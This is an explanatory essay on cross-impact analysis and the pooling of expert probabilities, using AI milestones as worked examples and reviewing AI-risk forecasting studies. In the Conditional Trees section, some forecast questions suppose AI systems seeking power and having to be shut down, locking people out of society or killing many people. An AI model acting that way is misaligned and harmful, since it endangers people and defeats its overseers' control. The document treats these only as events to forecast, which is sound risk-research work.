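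P(R and T) = 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.135

The expert said 0.12. The small difference comes from the missing arrow. In this network, R makes a disaster more likely and a disaster makes a treaty more likely, so R must also raise the probability of a treaty, from 0.20 to 0.225. The expert had judged that R's other effects on the treaty canceled this out. To include those effects, the analyst needs to add an arrow from R to T, and the network then needs seven questions, as many as the full tree.

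Another network does fit the expert's pairs. R and T are independent in the revised matrix, so the analyst could draw arrows from R to D and from T to D, with none between R and T. The arrows in such a network, like conditional probabilities, don't have to run from cause to effect, so one can go from the treaty to the disaster even though the expert expects disasters to lead to treaties. This network needs six answers, four of which are about D under each combination of R and T, so the expert still has to think about all three events at once.

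A network is therefore most useful when many events have little direct bearing on one another. In the 3D-printing study, Roponen and Salo built one with eleven factors and used it to explore what-if questions. They found almost no chance that printed spare parts would become important if the armed forces had very limited access to the parts' digital models.

The missing arrows in that network came from pairs the experts had skipped. An expert might skip a pair because the events are unrelated or because the question is too hard, so an analyst should ask which before removing an arrow.

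### Scenarios without probabilities

Some analysts avoid the problem by not using probabilities. The most developed method of this kind is cross-impact balance analysis, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2001. Critics had objected to basing complex calculations on experts' rough judgments, but his method requires only addition and comparison.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains it with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations. The analyst scores how strongly each person's opinion promotes or hinders each opinion in the others, usually from −3 to 3, and then tests every combination:

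1. Assume that everyone holds the opinion given in the combination.
2. For each person, add up the scores that the other four opinions give to agreeing, being indifferent and disagreeing.
3. Check whether the person's assumed opinion has the highest total, or ties for it.
4. Keep the combination only if all five people pass.

In one combination Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Tom respects Helen, so her opinion adds 3 to his total for agreeing, and Max's subtracts 2. Tom's total is then 1 for agreeing and 0 for indifference, so the combination fails. Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree.

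Weimer-Jehle calls these combinations "consistent", which here describes a single scenario in which no outcome is under pressure to change, rather than a set of probabilities. Ross (2026) makes the same distinction in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, which extends the method to scenarios that develop over time, and adds that the share of his simulated runs reaching an outcome is not its probability.

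The AI example shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose an analyst records three influences of equal strength: R promotes D, D promotes T, and T hinders R. If one of these events doesn't happen, its influence is reversed. A scenario then passes only if D's outcome matches R's, T's matches D's, and R's is the opposite of T's. The first two conditions make T match R, which contradicts the third, so all eight scenarios fail. Now suppose the analyst starts with all three events happening and keeps switching each outcome to the one with the higher total. The treaty stops the research, so the disaster no longer happens, and then neither does the treaty. The research starts again, and after six steps all three events are happening once more.

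Yet one of the eight scenarios must occur, and each has a probability of at least 0.03 in the tree above. The deadline could fall at any point in the cycle.

The scores can't supply the missing probabilities either. Doubling every score leaves the same scenarios consistent, so a score of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular change in probability. An analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios may discard a dangerous scenario that is quite likely.

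Cross-impact balances are better suited to finding futures that could last. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, uses them to study how ten global systems might settle into a stable pattern. Each system has three to five possible states, which for global governance range from minimal engagement to "thick global governance". According to the institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, software tests every combination to find those whose states support one another. That could help a planner choose a few futures to describe in detail, but the planner would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

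## Can several experts' answers be combined without new contradictions?

Yes, but the obvious method, averaging the experts' matrices cell by cell, can produce an inconsistent matrix even when each expert's own matrix is consistent.

This example uses two invented experts and two of the events, the disaster (D) and the treaty (T). Ana, a diplomat, expects a disaster and thinks a treaty would very probably follow. Ben, a security engineer, doubts that there will be a disaster and doubts that one would lead to a treaty.

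| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P(D)** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **P(T\|D)** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **P(T\|not D)** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **P(T)** | 0.74 | 0.10 | **0.42** |

Ana's answers are consistent, since 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, and so are Ben's. But the averages of their first three answers imply that P(T) is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.30, while the average of their answers for P(T) is 0.42.

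Averaging creates a contradiction because Ana gives high answers to both of the first two questions and Ben gives low ones. Their joint probabilities for D and T are 0.72 and 0.02, which average 0.37, but the product of the two average answers is only 0.25. The difference of 0.12 is the covariance of the two answers across the panel, and it would be zero if Ana and Ben agreed on either P(D) or P(T|D).

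An ordinary cross-impact matrix would hide this problem because it has no row for "not D". It uses P(D|T) instead, which is 0.97 for Ana and 0.20 for Ben, or 0.59 on average. The two products, 0.50 × 0.50 and 0.42 × 0.59, both round to 0.25, so the averaged matrix passes both the product check and the range check. Yet it implies that the probability of a treaty given no disaster is (0.42 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.34, when both experts said 0.10.

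Trees and networks don't avoid the difficulty. If the analyst averages Ana's and Ben's trees branch by branch, the result is consistent, but it depends on which event comes first. Starting with D gives probabilities of 0.50 for a disaster and 0.30 for a treaty, while starting with T gives 0.39 and 0.42. Pennock and Wellman (2013) proved in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* that any rule that combines experts' tables one at a time, not just averaging, must depend on the order of the events, follow one person regardless of the others, or sometimes overrule a unanimous panel. At least one study of AI events has averaged scenario probabilities and conditional probabilities separately.

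### Pooling whole distributions

The remedy is to combine the experts' scenario probabilities after working them out separately for each expert. In linear pooling, the analyst averages these probabilities, sometimes giving some experts more weight than others. In geometric pooling, the analyst takes a geometric average for each scenario and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With two equally weighted experts, the geometric average is the square root of the product of their probabilities. For D and T together, √(0.72 × 0.02) is 0.12. The four square roots add up to 0.64, so the pooled probability is 0.12 / 0.64, or 0.19.

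| | Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D and T** | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| **D only** | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| **T only** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Neither** | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| **P(D)** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| **P(T)** | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| **P(T\|D)** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Both pools are consistent because each is a joint distribution. Both also keep P(T|not D) at 0.10, the value Ana and Ben agree on. But they give very different probabilities for a treaty after a disaster.

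The linear pool's 0.74 is easiest to understand by counting. In 100 of Ana's futures, a disaster happens in 80, and a treaty follows in 72 of those. In 100 of Ben's, a disaster happens in 20, and a treaty follows in 2 of those. Together, that makes 74 treaties in 100 futures with a disaster. Ana therefore has four times Ben's weight on this question, purely because she thinks a disaster is four times as likely.

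### Who should gain influence after news?

Suppose the disaster happens, and Ana now gives the treaty a probability of 0.90 while Ben gives it 0.10. Averaging their new probabilities gives 0.50, but averaging their original distributions and then updating the result gives 0.74. Geometric pooling gives 0.50 in either order.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, count this in favor of the geometric method when the experts share the same information. If the order matters, someone who controls a piece of news can change the group's opinion by choosing when to release it.

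Elkin and Pettigrew disagree in *Opinion Pooling*. They imagine two equally good judges of horse racing, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks that a horse, Sugar, probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When the newspaper reports that she won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. Howard Raiffa showed how much more. If each judge's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the news, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, linear pooling gives the same answer whether the opinions are combined before or after the judges update on the news. For Ana and Ben, equal weights become 0.80 and 0.20.

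This is persuasive once the disaster has happened, but less so for a planner who wants to know today what would follow a disaster, since Ana may expect one only because she is gloomy about technology. Someone who asks a panel for P(T|D) may want the average view of diplomacy after a disaster, which is 0.50. It is fine to report that figure, but it can't be treated as a conditional probability in the same matrix as the averages for P(D) and P(T).

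Under geometric pooling, the forecast for one event can depend on which other events are on the list, so an analyst could shift it by adding an event. If the analyst had asked only about the disaster, the geometric pool of 0.80 and 0.20 would have been 0.50. Adding the treaty lowers it to 0.38, although neither expert has changed their mind about disasters. This happens because geometric averages are low where people disagree, and Ana and Ben disagree about what follows a disaster but not about what happens without one. Geometric pooling also lets a single expert rule out a scenario for the whole panel by giving it zero probability.

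Under linear pooling, the combined probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof that no pooling method with this property can also meet all three of these conditions: it gives the same answer whether experts update before or after pooling, it matches the experts when they all agree, and it doesn't let one expert alone determine the result.

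Linear pooling is probably the better choice for a cross-impact matrix because it is more practical. The analyst can average the experts' initial and joint probabilities directly, then divide to get the conditional ones. Geometric pooling needs a probability for every scenario, which a matrix usually does not determine.

Neither method suits experts with separate evidence. Dietrich and List describe a panel whose members each started with a much lower estimate and raised it to 0.9 because of private information. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should be above 0.9. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities here instead of averaging them. Experts on AI policy mostly read the same news, so averaging is usually the safer choice.

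### Losing an independence that everyone accepts

Linear pooling can also create a dependence between events that no expert believes exists. Suppose one expert thinks everything in AI will move quickly and puts both self-running research (R) and the treaty (T) at 0.90. Another puts both at 0.10. Each thinks the two events are independent, so their joint probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01. The linear pool gives each event 0.50 and both together 0.41, which makes P(T|R) 0.82.

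The 0.82 makes sense as a response to evidence, because someone who learns that R has happened has reason to trust the first expert, who also expected a treaty. But it does not show that the panel thinks research leads to treaties. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, when two people each treat two events as independent, a linear pool of their probabilities keeps that independence only if they agree on the probability of one of the events or one person has all the weight.

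Geometric pooling does better here because it would keep R and T independent, but it can also fail when there is a third event. Pennock and Wellman give an example in which two independent events both affect a third. The network that fitted the revised matrix has this structure, with arrows from R and T to D. If two experts accept that network but disagree about its probabilities, R and T will generally be dependent in their geometric pool.

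Dietrich and List doubt that pooling should preserve every independence the experts agree on. Some arise by numerical coincidence, and Dietrich and List would preserve only those that reflect the experts' beliefs about causes. An analyst who uses linear pooling should at least state which pairs of milestones the experts individually judged to be independent.

### Specialists, gaps and medians

Relying on each expert for a different subject seems reasonable but can create a contradiction. If the analyst trusts Ben on security and Ana on diplomacy, and so takes P(D) from Ben and everything about the treaty from Ana, the matrix will contain a P(T) of 0.74 while its other entries imply 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26. Ana's 0.74 depended on her own P(D), which the analyst has replaced with Ben's. Dietrich and List warn that linear pooling generally fails to give consistent probabilities if people's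 weights vary from event to event.

The analyst can still divide the work by asking Ben for P(D), asking Ana only for the two conditional probabilities, and calculating P(T) from them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, develop a related idea, in which a group first settles the probabilities of "basic" events and lets these constrain the rest. (Other researchers have weighted people by how consistent their answers are, which is a question about accuracy.)

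Skipped questions cause similar problems, because an analyst who averages the available answers will be averaging different people in different cells. Suppose Ben gives his two initial probabilities and skips the rest. The "average" for P(T|D) is then just Ana's 0.90, so a disaster and a treaty happen together in 0.50 × 0.90 = 45 futures out of 100, more than the 42 in which a treaty happens at all.

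Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed collecting all the experts' answers and finding the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from them. This applies the least-squares repair to a whole panel, and it works even if some experts skip questions. The method is too slow for hundreds of judges and thousands of events, so Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a faster approximation in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*.

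Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, objects that Osherson and Vardi's method gives people more influence if they state what their other answers already imply. In his example, exactly one of three things must happen. One person gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6, which implies 0.2 for the third. The group's probability for the third is 0.425 if the second person leaves that 0.2 unstated, and 0.35 if they state it. The objection matters for cross-impact matrices because nearly half the answers in them follow from the others.

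Pettigrew would fill each person's gaps before pooling. If their other answers don't determine a missing one, he uses the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the least information to the answers they gave. For Ben, that makes D and T independent, so his P(T|D) is 0.10 and the linear pool is 0.74 again. The guess happens to be right here, but Ben might have skipped the question because he found it hard, not because he thought the events were unrelated.

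Reporting a range avoids having to guess Ben's joint probability for D and T. Given his initial probabilities, it could be anything from 0 to 0.10, so the linear pool's P(T|D) must lie between 0.72 and 0.82. That range is narrow enough for most purposes without asking Ben for another estimate.

Medians are popular because one extreme answer can't move them far, but they don't prevent contradictions. Each of these three experts is consistent:

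| | P(D) | P(T) | P(T\|D) | P(D\|T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Expert 2** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| **Expert 3** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| **Median** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The medians are the same impossible numbers that earlier passed the product check but failed the range check. Taking medians of the scenario probabilities doesn't work either, because these experts each put 0.70 on a different scenario and 0.10 on each of the other three. All four medians are therefore 0.10 and sum to 0.40 instead of 1.

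### Delphi rounds

Traditionally, experts instead reduce their disagreements themselves by revising their answers over several Delphi rounds. *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques* (Enzer, 1970) was an early attempt to combine Delphi with cross-impact analysis. Enzer used the rounds both to choose the events and to estimate their impacts, and recorded the spread of answers in each cell. A wide spread along an event's row meant that the panel was unsure how that event would affect the others.

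*Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (Bañuls and Turoff, 2011) sets out a fuller procedure. A group develops the event set through Delphi and estimates the cross impacts collectively. The analyst then applies Turoff's formula and Interpretive Structural Modeling, which helps to produce a diagram of the events. The procedure can handle many events without much computing power, and Bañuls and Turoff intend it for organizations that plan continuously. However, Turoff's formula can't reveal contradictions, including any that came from combining the estimates.

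Delphi helps most if the experts converge because they have learned something. For example, Ben might tell Ana about safeguards she hadn't heard of. If they then agreed on P(D), the averages in the first table would be consistent, even if they still disagreed completely about the treaty. An analyst with time for only one more round should therefore focus on the events whose initial probabilities the experts disagree about.

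But the rounds don't guarantee a consistent result. In Lyly's trial with five students, each spent between 33 minutes and over two hours on the first round. Lyly then told them the direction and rough size of the others' judgments, without showing the judgments themselves, and they spent another 10 to 25 minutes revising. Even after the revisions, no joint distribution fitted the combined answers. The averaging may have caused the inconsistency, or the students' own answers may have been inconsistent.

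### When the panel splits into camps

Some disagreements persist through every round because the experts have different theories of what causes what. Suppose everyone on a panel gives R an initial probability of 0.60 and T 0.20. Half think that self-running research would frighten governments into a treaty, and the other half think that it would convince the leading country not to sign one.

| | P(T) | P(T\|R) | P(T\|not R) |
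|---|---|---|---|
| **"Fear" camp** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **"Lead" camp** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Linear pool** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The pooled probabilities are consistent, but no expert on the panel believes them. A diplomat who saw only the bottom row would conclude that progress in automating research doesn't affect the chances of a treaty, when every expert thinks it matters a great deal. A panel that unanimously thought R irrelevant would produce the same three numbers, as would the expert in the earlier example who couldn't decide between the two effects.

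Reporting a range of 0.10 to 0.30 for P(T|R) would at least show that the experts disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods like this, which represent a group's opinion by a set of distributions instead of one. But if the analyst reports only the ranges, readers can't tell that the experts who give T the high probability given R also give it the low probability given not-R.

The analyst should publish a separate matrix for each camp, pooling only the answers within it, and add an overall pool for readers who need a single number. Experts should be sorted into camps by the reasons they give, since two experts can give the same number for different reasons. The analyst should also justify the weights in the overall pool. If eight of ten experts belong to the "fear" camp, that may only reflect whom the analyst invited.

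Separate matrices also show which decisions depend on the dispute. If the "lead" camp is right, a government that wants a treaty should sign early, because the chance of a treaty falls from 0.35 to 0.10 once research is automated. If the "fear" camp is right, the best opportunity comes after automation, and the government should have a draft ready.

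## What has been tried with AI events?

Nobody seems to have published a complete cross-impact matrix of experts' probabilities for AI milestones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Conditional Trees*, a study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which seven people gave a full joint distribution over five events. Other researchers have mapped AI milestones, rated them, or asked for forecasts conditional on one of them.

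### Finding the events

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know which earlier events would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists, most of them in AI risk or machine learning, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-term forecasts.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for extinction, which the study defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000. The interviewee then named an event that was at least 10 percent likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot, and gave the new probability if it happened. The interviewee repeated this step for two later dates, so most interviews covered a single sequence of events, each raising the risk further. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later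 wrote that they should have.

The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most with detailed rules for resolving them. One is about AI systems locking people out of ordinary life by 2030. It resolves as yes if AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for a year, keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds. The thresholds are clear, but combining them in one question breaks Mitchell and Tydeman's rule of one event at a time. A forecaster who raises their estimate of extinction risk after a "lockout" may be thinking of only one of its forms.

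Eight superforecasters gave one-minute judgments on all 75 questions, which helped the team choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each of thirteen questions, two of which came from forecasting websites. Seven of them later answered two more of the study's questions. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts put it at 16.8 percent.

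The researchers ranked the questions by how much, on average, the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. They measured uncertainty by entropy, the quantity that the maximum-entropy rule maximizes. By this measure, the study's questions for 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

One superforecaster had a large influence on the ranking. The lockout question came first among the 2030 questions, with an average score of 3.6 percent, but this person's score was 25 percent. Among eight people, that score alone would produce an average of 3.1 percent even if everyone else scored zero. The superforecaster thought a lockout only 0.5 percent likely, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

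### What the consistency check could catch

For each question, the forecasters gave P(c), the probability of the earlier event, and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if that event happens. They had already given P(U), the overall probability of extinction. The survey software then asked them to revise their answers unless

P(U) > P(U|c) × P(c)

The joint probability of extinction and an earlier event can't be higher than the probability of extinction alone. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 0.2 percent, the earlier event at 10 percent, and extinction after that event at 5 percent. The joint probability is then 0.5 percent, more than double the forecaster's overall figure for extinction. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this kind of mistake at first. The software asked forecasters only once per question, but the researchers followed up on any answers that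 were still inconsistent.

This is the upper half of the range check. The lower half matters little unless an expert thinks extinction is a substantial risk. Suppose an expert puts extinction at 17 percent, thinks some reassuring event is 90 percent likely, and says that the event would cut the risk to 5 percent. These answers pass the survey's check, because 0.90 × 0.05 is only 0.045. But the remaining 0.125 of risk would have to come from futures without the event, which have a total probability of only 0.10, so the answers are inconsistent.

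The product check was not available, because nobody asked for P(c|U), the probability that the earlier event had happened if extinction did. In a cross-impact matrix, the survey would fill in only the initial probabilities and the extinction column. These answers have few ways to contradict one another. If every pair passes both halves of the range check, a joint distribution always exists, unless one event implies or excludes another by definition. For example, there is a joint distribution in which the earlier events are independent of one another in futures with extinction, and also in futures without it. Most contradictions come from questions about how the earlier events affect each other, which the survey left out.

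A consistent answer can also rest on an unexpected reading of the question. One event was that no "aligned AGI" exists by 2070, meaning no very general AI system that also does well on tests of whether it behaves as intended. On average, the experts multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 1.5 if this happened, while the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. The event also occurs if there is no AGI of any kind, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters had that safer world in mind.

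### Averages that nobody could believe

The software checked each person's forecasts separately, so the group's averages could still be inconsistent. These are the superforecasters' averages for four events that the team later studied together. The multiplier is P(U|c)/P(U).

| Event | Probability | Multiplier | Probability × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lockout**: AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | **2.1** |
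| **Pathogens**: by 2030, experts judge that small groups will be able to afford extinction-level pathogens | 39% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| **Deaths**: by 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6% | 23.2 | **1.4** |
| **Shutdown**: by 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 0.9 |

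The last column is P(c|U), the share of futures with extinction in which the earlier event also happens. For two of the four events it is above 1, which is impossible for a share. A respondent who gave these averages as answers would have failed the survey's own check.

No individual gave them. The superforecaster with the multiplier of 100 thought a lockout only 0.5 percent likely, and 100 × 0.005 is 0.5, which is a possible probability. The other seven put a lockout at 18 percent on average and saw little or no effect on extinction. Averaging combined their higher probabilities with the one person's multiplier. The same probably happened with the deaths question, whose high score also came from one strong opinion. Its seven multipliers must add up to about 162, so if six people saw no effect (a multiplier of 1), the seventh person's multiplier would be about 156.

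McCaslin and colleagues warn that one extreme response can dominate the average in so small a group, but that it might also represent a real faction in a larger population. That possibility is a reason to report the response, but the averages are still unsuitable as matrix entries.

### Sixteen scenarios

To find out how the four events work together, the team went back to the superforecasters in February and March 2024. Seven of them filled in a spreadsheet with sixteen rows, one for each combination of yes and no. In each row they entered the probability of that scenario and the probability of extinction if it happened. The scenario probabilities had to sum to 100 percent. The spreadsheet also showed each person the overall risk of extinction that their answers implied, which is the sum over all rows of

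P(scenario) × P(U|scenario)

With extinction as the fifth event, a joint distribution has 32 scenarios and 31 independent quantities. The spreadsheet collected all 31, as fifteen probabilities for scenarios of the other four events (the sixteenth follows from the others) and the risk of extinction in each of the sixteen. Each person therefore gave a complete joint distribution, from which an analyst could calculate every entry in a five-event matrix. Like the answers to a tree, these answers can't contradict one another once the scenario probabilities sum to 100 percent.

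These are the group results:

| What happens | Risk of extinction | Compared with the overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Any scenario (the overall risk)** | 0.94% | 1 |
| **None of the four events** | about 0.3% | 0.3 |
| **Pathogens and deaths, with or without the others** | 6.21% | 6.6 |
| **All four events** | about 10% | 10.7 |

The group gave pathogens and deaths together a probability of 2.82 percent. That combination therefore accounts for 0.0282 × 6.21 percent, or about 0.18 percentage points, which is almost a fifth of the overall 0.94 percent risk.

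The multiplier of 6.6 is much lower than the earlier answers would imply. In the earlier surveys, the pathogens event multiplied the risk by 1.9, and the deaths event multiplied it by 23.2. If the two events were independent, both in general and in futures with extinction, their combined multiplier would be the product, 44. For all four events the product is about 1,400, which would raise the original 0.25 percent to a probability of more than 350 percent.

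Overlap could explain some of the difference, since cheap pathogens might threaten humanity mainly by causing mass deaths. But it can't explain all of it, because 6.6 is also less than the 23.2 for deaths alone. Taken literally, the figures would mean that once AI has killed a million people, learning that anyone can make a deadly pathogen lowers the risk to humanity.

A more likely cause is the way the team calculated the multipliers. The 23.2 is an average of seven people's multipliers, and the 6.6 is one group average divided by another. These two methods can give very different results from the same answers. Suppose one person's risk rises from 0.1 to 10 percent and another's from 4.2 to 10 percent. Their multipliers are 100 and 2.4, which average 51, but their average risk rises from 2.15 to 10 percent, a multiplier of 4.7.

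The forecasters had also changed their minds between the surveys. One had raised their probability of extinction from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that intervening events, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have caused these revisions. The 4.2 percent estimate now had a large influence on the group's average.

### Where the 0.94 percent came from

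The two revisions don't fully explain why the average risk rose from 0.25 to 0.94 percent. The eight original figures must have added up to about 2.0 percentage points, and the revisions add 0.3 and 3.2, bringing the total to 5.5. Divided among the seven remaining participants, that is at most 0.79 percent, and less if the person who dropped out had given extinction any noticeable probability.

The rest probably comes from how the team combined the answers. It averaged the seven probabilities for each scenario, separately averaged the seven risks of extinction in that scenario, and multiplied the two averages. The result is a valid joint distribution, but its overall risk can differ from the average of the forecasters' overall risks.

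The lockout answers show how large this effect can be. Suppose two forecasters both put extinction at 0.1 percent. The first gives the unusual answers described above. The second puts a lockout at 18 percent and thinks it makes no difference.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lockout** | 0.5% | 18% | 9.25% |
| **Extinction if there is a lockout** | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
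| **Extinction if there is no lockout** | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| **Extinction overall** | 0.1% | 0.1% | **0.54%** |

The two people agree on the overall risk, but the separate averages imply a risk more than five times as high, because they combine the second person's view that a lockout is fairly likely with the first person's view that it would be very dangerous. Separate averages can also understate the risk, as they did with Ana and Ben.

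Linear pooling would keep the overall risk at 0.1 percent and put the risk after a lockout at 0.37 percent instead of 5.05 percent. The Institute has published the individual answers to the scenario exercise, so anyone can recalculate its tree with linear pooling. Until someone does, the 6.6 and 10.7 figures are best treated as rough.

Even a perfect calculation would represent the views of only seven people, all of whom were skeptical at the start. The worried experts never did the exercise because the researchers thought it was too laborious to ask of them. The team's diagram for the experts combines answers to three separate questions and contains no information about how the events affect one another.

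### Maps without probabilities

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, looked for early warning signs of major advances in AI. They used interviews with 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, about the limitations that kept machine learning from performing at the level of an average adult. They turned these limitations into milestones and drew an arrow from one milestone to another when progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", worth watching because it could unlock many others. One of their three candidates was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations.

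The map has no probabilities or deadlines. Cremer and Whittlestone allow for numbers in narrow subjects with good evidence, but warn that numbers might give "a false sense of certainty" on very broad questions. They drew the arrows themselves as an illustration, although their method calls for a group of experts to do it.

Such a map could still reduce the number of questions needed for a later matrix. If a first milestone is strictly necessary for a second, P(first|second) must be 1, and P(second|first) follows from the two milestones' individual probabilities. If those are 0.60 for the first and 0.30 for the second, P(second|first) must be 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. But most arrows mean only that one advance would help another, which fixes neither conditional probability.

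### Advice to use the method

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* encourages AI developers to use cross-impact analysis before major decisions, such as releasing a new model. A company might list events such as a competitor's launch, a funding round and the founding of a new rival, and ask how its own release would change the chances of each. The review advises companies to begin with their own staff and existing software, and to ask for probabilities instead of ratings. It supports cross-impact analysis less firmly than the Delphi technique, which it "strongly" recommends.

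The advice to collect probabilities is good, but the review also says that organizations then use statistical methods, usually Monte Carlo simulation, "to confirm the consistency of the estimates". Simulation can't do this, as the example of R, D and T showed, so a company that relied on it could approve an impossible matrix. The company should do the product check and the full test before running a simulation.

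The review rightly warns that simulation can neglect extreme outcomes. If an event has a probability of 0.25 percent, a simulation of 500 futures has a 29 percent chance of never including it. Simulating more futures would solve that problem but would not remove the inconsistency.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's 2022 manuscript, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes general morphological analysis, although the review cites their work as an example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI. In this method, the analyst divides a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each, and looks for combinations that fit together. Their study had 14 dimensions, such as how quickly AI advances and who develops it, and 47 conditions.

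The researchers received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact each would have. They told respondents to judge each condition independently, so nobody estimated how likely one would be given another. To score a pair of conditions, the researchers averaged the two likelihoods. The most general kind of AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race to develop it had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. This can't be the probability that both occur, because it is higher than the 0.51 for the first condition alone.

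The separate likelihoods can't be probabilities either. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in under 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and in over 40 years at 0.43. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities couldn't add up to more than 1, but the ratings add up to 1.51. They make more sense as ratings of how plausible each answer seemed.

An algorithm then grouped the pairs into four futures. In one, called "Emergence", a non-Western state makes very rapid progress during an arms race. These futures can help people imagine what might happen, as Kilian and colleagues intended, but their scores are a poor guide to how probable they are. If a future combined 14 independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.50, the average would be 0.50, but the probability of all 14 occurring together would be about 0.006 percent.

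### Forecasts that assume a capability

Forecasters have also estimated the risk of a specific harm if AI reaches a specific capability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

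According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent. The researchers then described thirteen things that language models might be able to do. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

An expert who gave these two answers could give that test result a probability of at most 0.20, since 0.20 × 1.5 is 0.3. The forecasts assumed that AI would reach the capability in early 2026, and most participants expected it only after 2030, so their answers probably pass this check. But when the Institute and a partner organization tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it already matched the top team. Experts who stand by their conditional answer should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5 percent, unless something else they had learned gave them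 reason to lower it.

The experts in the study also estimated the risk with safeguards in place, which makes the study similar to the example of R, D and T. The median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and 0.4 percent if there were also strong safeguards. The safeguards included protections against misuse of the models, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

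So one study covers a capability milestone, a set of governance milestones and a disaster. To complete the joint distribution, an analyst would also need to know how likely the safeguards are, with and without the capability. That would help to interpret the 1.25 percent as well. If it describes a world without the safeguards, they cut the risk by about two thirds. But an expert may have allowed for a 50 percent chance that governments and companies would adopt them anyway. The risk without safeguards would then have to be 2.1 percent, because half of 2.1 plus half of 0.4 is 1.25, and the safeguards would cut it by about four fifths. (Both calculations treat the medians as one person's answers, which they may not be.)

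A later exercise used the result of an experiment as the condition. Active Site, a research organization, ran a randomized trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. Such a result would be evidence about the risk, since publishing a trial doesn't cause an outbreak. After the forecasters saw the actual results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together, which should also make averaging them safer.

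### The 2026 panel forecasts

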